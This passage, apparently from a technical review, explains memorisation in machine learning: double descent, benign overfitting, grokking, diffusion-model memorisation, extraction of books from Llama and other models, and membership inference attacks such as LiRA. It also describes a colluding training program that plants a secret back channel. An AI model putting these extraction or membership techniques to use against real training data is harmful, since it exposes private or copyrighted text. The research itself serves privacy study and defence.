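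*A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) proposes counting a model's effective parameters from the weights that its predictions place on the training labels. A model that always predicts the average label has one effective parameter, while a model that copies the label of the nearest training example has as many as there are training examples. When effective parameters were measured at new inputs, the double descent curves became U-shaped, because the count stopped rising once the models fitted their data exactly. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extended the measure to neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 and also found that larger networks do not necessarily learn more complex functions for unseen images. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) similarly argues that, in the second descent, larger models fit the training data about equally well but can be easier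 to compress.

Curth and colleagues also explain why statisticians overlooked double descent for so long. The classical gap formula, σ²(1 + p/N), is for test points with the same inputs as the training points. At those inputs, a model that fits the data exactly reproduces the training noise however many parameters it has, so its excess error is σ² at both g = 1 and g = 100. The second descent can therefore appear only when the model is tested on new inputs.

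This objection weakens the use of p/N as a measure of overfitting, but the peak is still a problem for anyone who enlarges an unregularised model one feature at a time. The objection also does not apply directly to a ratio in bits, which measures how much a model can store, not how complex its predictions are.

### When a model can absorb noise harmlessly

In the isotropic model, enough parameters make the noise term σ²/(g − 1) small, but the fit then loses the signal. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when a minimum-norm fit can keep the effect of noise small without losing the signal. They call this benign overfitting, because the model fits every noisy label and still predicts almost as well as possible.

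Real data tend to vary a lot in a few directions and a little in many others. Write λ₁, λ₂, … for the variances in the different directions, from largest to smallest. Apart from constant factors, fitting the noise adds an error of

σ² × (k/N + N/R)

where k is the number of strong directions and R is the effective number of weak ones, the square of the sum of their variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. If the weak directions all have the same variance, R is simply how many there are, and it is smaller if a few of them dominate. The boundary k is the smallest number for which the variances left over add up to at least a fixed multiple of N times the largest of them. To preserve the signal, the sum of all the variances, divided by the largest, must also be small compared with N.

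Suppose there are 1,000 examples, ten strong directions with variance 1, and a million weak directions with variance 0.00001. Then k/N is 0.01 and N/R is 0.001, so the noise adds only about 1% of σ² to the error. The variances add up to 20, far below 1,000, so the fit also preserves the signal.

The weak directions can absorb label noise with little effect on other predictions because the weak parts of different inputs barely overlap. The weak part of each input has a squared length of about 10, while the dot product of the weak parts of two different inputs is typically about 0.01. The model can therefore fit the noise in one label by adding a small multiple of that example's weak part to the weights. This moves the prediction for that example to match its label, but changes the prediction for any other input by only about a thousandth as much. The strong directions, which carry the signal,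 are almost unaffected.

Overfitting stops being benign when any of these conditions fails. If there were 2,000 weak directions instead of a million, N/R would be 0.5, and a large share of the noise would carry over into new predictions. If the number of strong directions is comparable to N, the excess error is at least a constant fraction of σ². With isotropic data, the model fails to learn the signal, because all directions are equally strong and their variances add up to p.

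Bartlett and colleagues found that overfitting is benign only under very narrow conditions when the data have infinitely many dimensions and a fixed pattern of variances. If the kth variance is proportional to 1/(k^α (ln(k + 1))^β), α must be exactly 1 and β must be above 1. If the variances decline faster, the weak directions contain too little variation to absorb the noise. The conditions are much broader when the number of dimensions is finite but very large. Even if the original variances shrink exponentially, adding a little isotropic noise to the inputs can provide enough weak directions, as long as there are many more dimensions than examples. The total added variation must be small compared with N, but not exponentially small.

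These results assume that training minimises the ordinary squared length of the weights. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) studies other measures of size, and shows that even with one as common as the sum of absolute weights, overfitting can be benign for normally distributed data but not for other data, or the reverse. "Benign" refers only to the average error on ordinary test inputs. The model has still stored the noise, and wrong labels that do no harm on average can make it more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

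### Grokking

Bartlett and colleagues' theory describes the model at the end of training. During training, a network may learn general patterns and individual examples at different speeds, so it also matters when training stops.

Small transformers that learn arithmetic sometimes reach 100% accuracy on the training set long before their accuracy on new problems rises at all. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Song and Ye tested whether it happens whenever a model has enough capacity to memorise its training set, using division modulo a prime number. Modulo 7, for example, 3/5 equals 2, because 2 × 5 = 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. For each prime, they trained models on half of all possible problems and tested them on the other half, with ten random starts for each model size.

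*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* describes three regimes as models grow. The smallest models underfit, with low accuracy on both the training and test halves of the data. Somewhat larger ones generalise immediately, with test accuracy rising alongside training accuracy. The largest ones grok, meaning they fit the training data first and generalise much later. The smallest models that succeeded often had an estimated capacity slightly too low to store the training answers, so they must have found a more compact solution than a list of those answers.

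To explain the boundary between immediate generalisation and grokking, Song and Ye measured two times separately. The generalisation time is the number of passes a model needs to reach 99% test accuracy on the division problems. The memorisation time is the number it needs to fit the same quantity of random labels, which it can only memorise. Both times fall as models grow, but memorisation time falls faster at first. Grokking starts near the size at which memorisation becomes faster than generalisation.

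Their fitted curves show how much spare capacity a model can have without grokking. For the prime 113, the training answers contain about 43,000 bits. A model with 120,000 parameters has a capacity of about 94,000 bits, more than twice as much. But it would need about 3,700 passes to memorise that many bits of random labels and only about 220 to learn division, so it generalises without grokking. A model with 300,000 parameters would need about 50 passes to memorise and 80 to generalise, and it groks. The curves cross at around 240,000 parameters, where the capacity is over four times the size of the data.

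Across ten primes, the crossing point had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the model size at which grokking began, although grokking typically began in models about a third smaller than predicted. The curves also implied that above a prime of about 168, memorisation would never be the faster process and no model would grok reliably. Song and Ye still saw consistent grokking at 173, 181 and 191, but not at 193, 197 or 199, so reliable grokking did stop, though at a somewhat larger prime than predicted. After recalibration, the match also held when they changed the learning rate, the weight decay or the arithmetic operation, but results for network depth were inconclusive. Nobody has yet shown that the same two timescales predict how a large language model trained on ordinary text behaves.

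Grokking and double descent seem to be related. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) trained models of different sizes on modular addition and found that smaller training sets tended to produce double descent. With less data, memorising is easier and the general rule is harder to find, so models across a wider range of sizes memorise without generalising.

### Memorisation in diffusion models

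Image generators usually learn in the reverse order, generalising before they memorise. A diffusion model creates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. It learns to do this by predicting the noise that its developers added to training images. A model that minimised this training loss exactly would only reproduce those images, so a perfect fit would mean pure memorisation.

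In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated image as memorised if its distance from the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance from the second nearest. A network with 4 million parameters produced good images after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset, but memorised images began to appear only after about 300 steps per training image. With 1,000 training images, the model therefore generates good new faces between about 100,000 and 300,000 steps, and with 32,768 it continues to do so until almost 10 million steps.

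This is because the exact solution is very jagged when there are many images, with a separate feature around each one. Networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and the smooth part of the solution is close to what they would learn from unlimited data. They fit the jagged part only much later.

Doubling the network's width halved both the time it took to learn and the time it took to memorise, but the dataset size at which the window closes stayed about the same across the three widths tested. Above a second, larger dataset size, which depends on the network, the model cannot represent the jagged solution and so never memorises, however long it trains.

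Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, found an intermediate stage between memorising and generalising. As the dataset outgrows what the model can store, the model starts to repeatedly generate "spurious" images that match no training image. These become common near the transition and then rare again. In a toy model trained on points from a circle, two points produced two isolated memories, nine produced the first spurious ones, and a thousand produced the whole circle. Pham also found that wider networks needed more data to make the transition. This is compatible with Bonnaire and colleagues' result if training length is fixed, because a wider network then gets further into the memorising phase.

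### Repeated passes over scarce data

When data are scarce, developers can train on them repeatedly, which gives a model more time to memorise. But the number of passes alone does not determine when memorisation starts. In Bonnaire and colleagues' main experiments, each step used at most 512 images, so for the larger datasets, 300 steps per training image always came to about 150,000 passes. This left open whether memorisation starts after a fixed number of passes, so they repeated the experiment with every training image in every step, which meant that all models had seen each image equally often at any given step. Larger datasets still delayed memorisation in proportion to their size, so a model can make more passes over a larger dataset before it starts to memorise.

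Song and Ye likewise found that models needed more passes through the data to memorise random labels when the labels filled more of the model's capacity. At the smallest fraction they tested, just under 2% of capacity, fitting the labels still took about 15 passes. Language models can memorise individual passages faster than that, so the figure doesn't show how many times private text can safely be repeated.

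Morris and colleagues trained models on small text datasets with the same extreme repetition as in their experiments on random tokens. When the text fitted within a model's capacity, the model mostly memorised individual sequences, and its loss on new text got worse. When the text exceeded capacity, the model learned patterns that carried over to new text. The researchers had removed duplicate sequences beforehand, so each sequence in a dataset was repeated equally often. In a web corpus, some documents occur thousands of times and most only once, so a single pass over the corpus can repeat a few documents thousands of times.

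Nakkiran and colleagues also found double descent over training time. Test error fell, rose and then fell again as the same network continued to train on the same data. Stopping at the first rise may therefore miss a later improvement, but training for longer gives the model more time to memorise its training examples.

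## What models memorise and what can be extracted from them

A language model cannot retain most of the exact wording of training data that far exceed its capacity, but it still retains some passages almost word for word. Researchers have three main ways of deciding whether a model has memorised a text, and these can give different results for the same text.

### Three tests for memorisation

Suppose the sentence "The Hallorans' safe opens with 381174" appears once in a training set and nowhere else.

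A counterfactual test compares models trained with the sentence to models trained without it. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined the score for classifiers. For a training example with input x and label y,

memorisation = P(model predicts y after training on all the data) − P(model predicts y after training on all the data except this example)

The probabilities reflect the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters. If 95% of models label an image correctly when trained on it and 15% do when trained without it, its score is 0.8. In expectation, the average score over a training set equals the generalisation gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy), so a classifier that correctly labels every training image and 76% of test images has an average score of about 0.24.

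*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) applied the idea to text. The experiments used 400 trained models, according to *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), and the texts with high scores were generally unconventional, such as tables, bullet lists, multilingual text and passages in capitals. Training hundreds of copies of a large model is impractical, and the models in these experiments were orders of magnitude smaller than GPT-3.

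An extraction test needs only one model. The tester gives it the opening of a text and checks whether it produces the rest. In the standard version, the prefix is 50 tokens long, the model generates the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding), and the next 50 tokens must match the original exactly. In the safe example, the prefix would be just "The Hallorans' safe opens with".

Morris and colleagues use the compression test, which measures how many fewer bits it takes to encode data with the trained model than with a reference model. Six random digits take about 20 bits to encode. If the trained model gives them a probability of 1/2, they take 1 bit, so the model has memorised about 19 bits.

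All three tests can detect the safe's combination. They differ on texts that a model could produce anyway, or has seen many times.

| Training text | Counterfactual test | Extraction test | Compression test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safe's combination, seen once | Memorised | Memorised, if the model completes it | Memorised, about 19 bits |
| A sum that the model can work out | Not memorised | Looks memorised | Not memorised, if the reference can also do sums |
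| A phrase that the prompt tells the model to repeat | Not memorised | Looks memorised | The instruction makes no difference, because the code length leaves out the prompt |
| A famous line found on thousands of pages | Not memorised, if the tester removes only one copy | Memorised | Depends on whether the reference has seen the line too |

A counterfactual test that removes one document at a time can miss the texts that a model has memorised best. The famous line has thousands of copies in the training data, so removing one barely changes the model.

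Morris and colleagues do not accept a model's output as proof of memorisation, partly because of sums and repeated phrases. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) agree that a match alone is not proof. They asked an open model, OLMo 2 32B Instruct, to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 others, and it repeated both kinds equally often. They also tried a procedure that searches for a prompt that makes the model output a chosen text, and succeeds if it finds a prompt shorter than the text. With Llama 2 13B, this worked on a well-known line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, after the model's training had ended.

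Their remedy is to run the same procedure on control texts, which resemble the training texts but cannot have been in the training data. A training text counts as memorised only if it scores higher than almost all the controls. With N controls,

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If the controls are a fair match, a text the model has never seen will get a p-value of 1% or less at most 1% of the time.

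They applied this to 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from articles dated after it. Given 50 tokens of a passage, the model reproduced the next 10 exactly for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction was just predictable text. For continuations of 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% for the training passages and about 0.04% for the newer ones. The 0.04% comes from a single match, and that passage turned out to have been in the training data. Long matches are therefore good evidence of memorisation, but short ones are weak evidence without controls.

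### Why an accurate classifier may have to memorise

Feldman argues that accuracy sometimes requires memorisation. He observes that most categories have a long-tailed distribution, meaning that they contain a few common subgroups and a great many rare ones. Photographs labelled "bird" include thousands of close-ups of sparrows, but perhaps only one photograph of some unusual species seen from below.

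In any sample from a long-tailed distribution, many subgroups appear exactly once. A learner often cannot infer the label of such an example from the rest of the sample, because what it has learned about other subgroups does not carry over. It then has to memorise the label to get the example right.

Whether that helps with new data depends on how common the subgroup is. In a training set of n examples, a singleton may come from a subgroup that makes up about 1/n of all data. More members of that subgroup will turn up later, and the memorised example helps to label them. Other singletons may be outliers that will hardly ever recur, and memorising those gains nothing. The learner cannot tell the two kinds apart from one example, so it has to memorise the outliers too or lose accuracy on the more common subgroups.

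Feldman put a number on that loss. Writing α for the frequency of a subgroup,

excess error ≥ τ × (number of singletons that the model gets wrong)

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

The averages are over the possible subgroup frequencies, each weighted by its chance of producing exactly one example. τ is therefore the expected frequency of a subgroup that has appeared exactly once.

For example, suppose there are 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 examples, and the frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. Then τ is about 0.47/n, roughly five times the frequency of the rarest subgroup. About 17% of the examples are singletons. Getting them all wrong would add 0.17 × 0.47, or 8 percentage points, to the error. With ten classes, a tenth of random guesses are right, which reduces the increase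 to Feldman's figure of about 7 points. The lowest possible error in this setting is about 15%, so not memorising the singletons raises it by almost half.

The argument also covers some wrong labels. If a singleton's given label is more likely to be right than any other label, the best policy is to fit it, even though some labels fitted this way will be wrong. In a common subgroup, the other examples show which labels are wrong, and memorising those labels can do harm.

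This is a stronger claim than benign overfitting. Bartlett and colleagues showed that a model can fit noise without much harm to its predictions, but Feldman points out that a method that leaves the noise unfitted does at least as well in such settings. With long-tailed data, a method that leaves singletons unfitted does worse.

### Tests of the long-tail argument

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for these effects in image classifiers. Because removing each image in turn and retraining would have taken millions of training runs, they trained each classifier on a random 70% of the training images. They trained 2,000 classifiers on ImageNet and 4,000 each on CIFAR-100 and MNIST's handwritten digits. Each image was therefore left out of training for about 30% of the classifiers on its dataset, and they compared those classifiers' predictions for the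 image with the predictions of the rest.

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. The difference is modest, but the memorised images included outliers and mislabelled pictures, which one would expect to contribute less to accuracy than the average image.

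The theory also predicts that some test images depend on a single memorised training image. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 points. They found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and only 35 in MNIST, where the images vary little. The ImageNet pairs involved 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, and 1,298 of these depended on one training image. In CIFAR-100, removing the training images in the pairs cut accuracy on the matching test images from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the 2.5-point drop in overall accuracy.

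Some of this is an artefact of how people collected the images. CIFAR-100 has many near-duplicates and photographs taken together, and when a training image raised accuracy on a test image by more than 40 points, the two were almost always related in one of these ways. But more than 80% of the effects were smaller, and most of those pairs showed similar-looking objects in unrelated photographs.

In an earlier experiment in 2017, Arpit and colleagues found that some forms of regularisation made networks worse at fitting random labels while hardly affecting their accuracy on real ones. They concluded that learning does not require memorisation, which seemed to count against the theory. Feldman replies that nearly all of the regularised networks must have memorised many of the real training labels, because they fitted those labels almost perfectly but reached a test accuracy of at most 78%.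 Two methods left the fit slightly short of perfect, and with these, test accuracy fell along with the ability to fit random labels.

Other objections concern how widely the theory applies. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that memorising many wrong labels may degrade a model, and that it is unclear whether the theoretical results hold for more typical datasets. The argument also concerns labels, which contain much less information than text. An ImageNet label carries at most ten bits, whereas a page of text carries thousands. The need to remember that an odd-looking object is a bobsled does not explain why a language model should store a page word for word. Feldman cites later theoretical work in which accurate learning requires storing information about whole examples, but only for some data distributions.

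Memorised text seems hard to separate from general ability. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) tested confining memorised sequences to a dedicated set of neurons by masking the training updates. The model learned more slowly and ended up with a much higher loss on new text, and removing the dedicated neurons raised the loss further. This result covers only one method, and a better one might separate the two.

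### The probability of extracting a passage

Greedy decoding gives a yes or no answer, but language models normally choose each token at random according to its probability. The same prompt may produce a memorised passage on one attempt and something else on the next. The probability of getting the whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(passage | prefix) = P(token 1 | prefix) × P(token 2 | prefix, token 1) × …

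These products shrink quickly as passages get longer. If every token has a probability of 90%, a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and a 100-token passage only about 0.003%. Ordinary prose contains many points where several words would fit, so the product for an unfamiliar passage is usually tiny.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, count a 50-token passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%. This requires the token probabilities to have a geometric mean of at least about 87%, and no more than three of the 50 can be as low as 10%. A tester who has the weights and the text can calculate the passage's probability without sampling, because a single pass of the text through the model gives every token's probability.

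The average number of attempts needed to extract a passage word for word is the inverse of the probability that the model generates it. Llama 1 30B generates one passage from *The Great Gatsby* with a probability of 35%, so extracting it takes fewer than three attempts on average. At a probability of 0.1%, it would take about a thousand. Extraction is harder than these numbers suggest for an attacker who does not already have the text, because nothing in the output shows which of the thousand attempts is the real passage.

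### Which books models store

Cooper and colleagues applied this measure to 200 books and 14 open-weight models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used for training. They chose half at random, and the rest included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. In each book, they started a new test passage every ten characters, with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token continuation. They then calculated coverage, the share of the book's characters that fall within at least one extracted continuation.

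Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised the most, had coverage below 2% for most of the 200 books. But it had memorised *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost completely, with coverage of about 96% for *Harry Potter*. The table shows how much of two books could be extracted at higher thresholds. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by one of the authors suing Meta.

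| Model | Book | Coverage at probability ≥ 1% | ≥ 10% | ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

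Cooper and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 70B with only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, and it generated nearly the whole book. The output scored 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting.

A 70-billion-parameter model has enough capacity to store a few books, since a novel of this length would fill only about two millionths of that capacity.

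The ratio of data to capacity does not predict which model memorises more. Coverage of *Harry Potter* is far higher in Llama 3.1 70B than in Llama 1 65B, even though Meta trained the newer model on about ten times as many tokens per parameter, which should leave less room for any one book. Coverage also varies widely between models of similar size from different developers. For *The Alchemist*, it is about 49% in Llama 3.1 70B, 6% in Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% in DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model. How often each model was trained on the text probably matters more than the overall ratio, but developers do not publish this.

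Control experiments make it unlikely that these matches are coincidences. Llama models assigned every passage from four books published after their training a probability less than a trillionth of the 0.1% threshold, except for copyright notices and popular quotations. Microsoft's Phi 4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books. The only passages it produced from a book that Llama 3.1 70B had largely memorised were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which it had very likely seen elsewhere.

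Low measured coverage does not prove that a book is absent from a model, because the prefixes may be too short. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes.

The 0.1% threshold also misses a lot of memorised text that is too improbable to extract. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* compared four books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with later books by the same authors. After removing quotations from older works, Cooper and colleagues found that the most probable 50-token passage in each unseen book had a probability between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. They counted a passage from the matching training book as memorised if it was more probable than that. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53% of *The Hunger Games*, but almost none of *Killer Instinct*. Each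 threshold rests on a single control book, so the false-positive rate is unknown.

The model was likely to reproduce only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing once, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a text "extractably memorised" only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and the model reproduces it within a realistic number of attempts.

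Memorised text can be extracted from commercial models as well as open-weight ones. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting books from production language models* that four commercial models on sale in 2025 could reproduce long stretches of some books, though most attempts yielded little.

### Near-verbatim copies and model size

Exact matching misses copies that differ only in a comma or a space. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) also counts continuations within five token edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. Adding up the probabilities of all such variants is infeasible, since replacing just two tokens out of 50 allows more than a trillion. The method instead follows the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and adds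 up the probabilities of the final ones that are within five edits of the original, which gives a lower bound on the true probability.

For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B's greedy continuation is slightly wrong, so the standard test would not count the passage as extracted. Yet the exact text has a probability of 14%, and the near-verbatim versions together have a probability of at least 72%.

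For OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, the extraction rate depended heavily on the method:

| Method | Exact copies only | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of the model had lower rates on all these measures, and a smaller gap between the greedy and the probability-based figures. Standard tests therefore underestimate extraction most in large models.

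The growth was much steeper for *The Great Gatsby* in the Llama 2 family. The number of passages that Cooper and colleagues could extract, counting near-verbatim copies, rose from 240 at 7 billion parameters to 535 at 13 billion and 4,324 at 70 billion, an 18-fold increase for ten times the parameters. The number extractable only in near-verbatim form rose from 76 to 1,606. In the largest model, four-fifths of these had no chance of being reproduced exactly, often because of a trivial difference such as a missing space after a dash.

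In 2023, Carlini and colleagues reported that models reproduce more of their training data when they are larger and when they are given longer prefixes, and that they are more likely to reproduce text that appears many times in that data. These trends are averages, and individual books can be exceptions. At the 50% threshold, for instance, Pythia 12B has slightly higher coverage of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B.

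### Why the average extraction rate can be close to zero

Morris and colleagues seem to contradict the book studies. They trained models on web text after removing every duplicate sequence, then prompted the models with 32 tokens from each 64-token sequence. When the training set was very small, they could extract all of it. As it grew, the extraction rate fell until it almost exactly matched the rate for 10,000 sequences the models had never seen. They concluded that all the remaining extraction came from generalisation.

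But the two sets of results are about different texts. Morris and colleagues measured the average over sequences that each appeared once, in models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. By the standard of matched controls, equal rates for seen and unseen text are no evidence of memorisation. The book studies examined particular works in much larger models, and some of those works are widely quoted and copied online.

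Averages are low in the book studies too. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but this average doesn't show how the memorised text is distributed across books. A model could reach it by storing about 1,200 of the nearly 200,000 books in full and nothing from the others, or by storing less than two pages of every book. The actual distribution is uneven, and the memorised text includes whole novels.

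Duplication explains at least part of the unevenness. The seven largest models that Cooper and colleagues tested, from four developers, had all memorised the same two regions of *Beloved*. Both regions contain famous quotations that appear on many websites, so the quotations probably occur many times in the training data.

Cooper and colleagues also dispute the general conclusion that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation. They argue that Morris and colleagues did not account for near-duplicates of training text among the sequences they treated as unseen. A model that has memorised a slightly different copy of a test sequence may complete the sequence from memory, which makes generalisation look more successful than it is. They add that failing to find memorisation with one extraction method does not rule out finding it with another.

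Large models have memorised content even from heavily deduplicated text, as *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) notes. One likely reason is that deduplication often works on whole documents, so a paragraph quoted in a thousand different articles can remain in all of them.

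## Inferring whether an example was in the training data

Membership inference reveals only whether a given example was in a model's training set, but even that can cause harm. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set also learns the diagnosis. Authors can use the same method to find out whether a developer trained a model on their books, and attackers who extract text from a model use it to tell real training text from plausible text the model made up.

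### The membership game

Researchers define membership inference as a game, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues describe in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021). A challenger trains a model on a random sample of data and tosses a coin. The challenger then picks an example from the training set (a member) on heads, or draws a new example from the same source (a non-member) on tails. The attacker receives the example, can query the model, and guesses whether the example is a member.

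Most attacks give each example a score and guess "member" if the score is above a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack labels as members. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it labels as members. The difference between the two rates is the attacker's advantage, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

Lowering the threshold raises both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. The ROC curve plots the first against the second for every threshold, and the AUC is the area under this curve. The AUC equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

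Averages such as the AUC can hide serious privacy leaks. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. The first identifies a known 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the second is right 50.05% of the time for everyone. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first really threatens anyone's privacy. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

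### The loss threshold and the generalisation gap

Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so the simplest attack classifies an example as part of the training data whenever its loss is below a fixed threshold. Yeom and colleagues analysed this attack in 2018, and the journal version of their paper, *Overfitting, robustness, and malicious algorithms*, relates the attack's success to the generalisation gap.

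Suppose the loss can never exceed some number B, and the attacker guesses "non-member" with probability loss/B. Non-members then get that label with a probability equal to the average test loss divided by B, and members with a probability equal to the average training loss divided by B. Subtracting one from the other gives

advantage = generalisation gap / B

If a classifier's loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, B is 1 and the attack guesses "member" whenever the classifier is right. If the classifier gets 2% of its training images and 9% of its test images wrong, the attack labels 98% of members and 91% of non-members as members, so its advantage is 0.07. The advantage would be 0.14 against Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network trained on true labels, and 0.90 against the same network trained on random ones.

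Yeom and colleagues derived a similar result for regression models whose errors follow a normal distribution. An attacker who knows how widely the errors spread on training and test data can work out whether an observed error is more likely on training data or on test data. If test errors spread twice as widely as training errors, the attacker's advantage is about 0.32.

Overfitting is therefore sufficient for leakage on average, but the simple attack may still be unable to identify any member with confidence. Carlini and colleagues tried a loss threshold on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a gap of eight percentage points between training and test accuracy. The attack was right 60% of the time, an advantage of 0.20. This is more than the accuracy gap alone would give, because the loss also reflects the model's confidence. Yet among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which the attack rated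 most likely to be members, only 48% were members. All of the 1% with the highest losses were non-members, as the attack predicted. Many images are so easy that a model classifies them confidently without having been trained on them, so a very low loss is poor evidence of membership.

### Leakage without overfitting

Yeom and colleagues also proved that an attacker can tell exactly which examples a model was trained on even when the model hardly overfits. In their proof, whoever writes the training program colludes with the attacker, and the two share a few secret keys. For each training image, the program uses each key to generate an image that looks like random noise and a random-looking label, then adds these pairs to the training set. To test whether an image was in the training set, the attacker uses the keys to generate the same pairs from it and checks whether the model gives the secret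 images their secret labels.

Yeom and colleagues proved their theorem for an idealised version, in which the model looks up the secret answers and otherwise behaves like an honestly trained one. With k keys and labels that carry m bits each,

advantage = 1 − μ − 2^(−mk)

where μ is the usually tiny chance that a newly drawn example is already in the training set. The last term is the chance that a non-member passes the test by luck. With ten classes and three keys, this is one in a thousand. Ordinary images almost never coincide with the secret ones, so the gap between training and test error barely changes.

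The practical version needs spare capacity. Three extra ten-class labels for each of 50,000 images carry about 500,000 bits, or 0.3 bits for each parameter of the small Inception network. Yeom and colleagues found that deep image classifiers could store the secret pairs with very little loss of accuracy.

### Comparing the model with reference models

Few developers build such a back channel on purpose, but ordinary models also leak more about their training data than the simple loss attack can detect. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) explains that a fixed loss threshold cannot distinguish an easy example outside the training data from a hard one in it. A stronger attack compares the model's loss on an example with the loss expected for that example.

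Carlini and colleagues' likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, uses reference models to infer whether an example was in the target model's training data. The attacker trains these models in the same way as the target but on different random samples of data, only some of which contain the example. The attacker then records each reference model's loss on the example and fits one normal distribution to the losses of models trained on it and another to the losses of the rest. If the target model's loss is more likely under the first distribution, the example was probably in its training data.

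Suppose an ordinary photograph of a cat has a loss of about 0.1 whether or not a model was trained on it, while an unusual photograph has a loss of about 0.5 in models trained on it and 3 in other models. If the target model has a loss of 0.1 on the cat and 0.6 on the unusual photograph, a fixed threshold ranks the cat as the more likely member. LiRA correctly treats the 0.6 as strong evidence of membership and the 0.1 as no evidence, because it compares each loss with the losses of models trained with and without that example. Feldman's memorisation score uses the same comparison.

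The Neyman-Pearson lemma guarantees that no test identifies more members at a given false-positive rate than one based on the true likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates that ratio, because it uses only the loss and assumes that losses are normally distributed. Even so, Carlini and colleagues found it ten times more powerful than earlier attacks at low false-positive rates.

Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, used LiRA on more than 1,000 image classifiers and found that it generally succeeded more often when the generalisation gap was larger. For one classifier with a gap of 23 points, LiRA identified 19.56% of the training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Training on randomly altered copies of the images, with several kinds of alteration combined, cut the gap to 6 points and the share identified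 to 0.18%. However, the gap doesn't fully determine LiRA's success, since randomly mirroring images widened the gap to 26 points but cut the share identified to 4.5%.

### More parameters in linear regression

Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *Parameters or Privacy*, proved that adding parameters makes membership easier to infer in one kind of linear regression. Each example has D independent, normally distributed features. The value to predict is a weighted sum of all D features plus noise of variance σ². The true weights are random, each with variance 1/D. The model uses p of the features and fits n examples exactly with the minimum-norm solution, so p must be larger than n. The theorem describes the limit in which n, p and D grow together.

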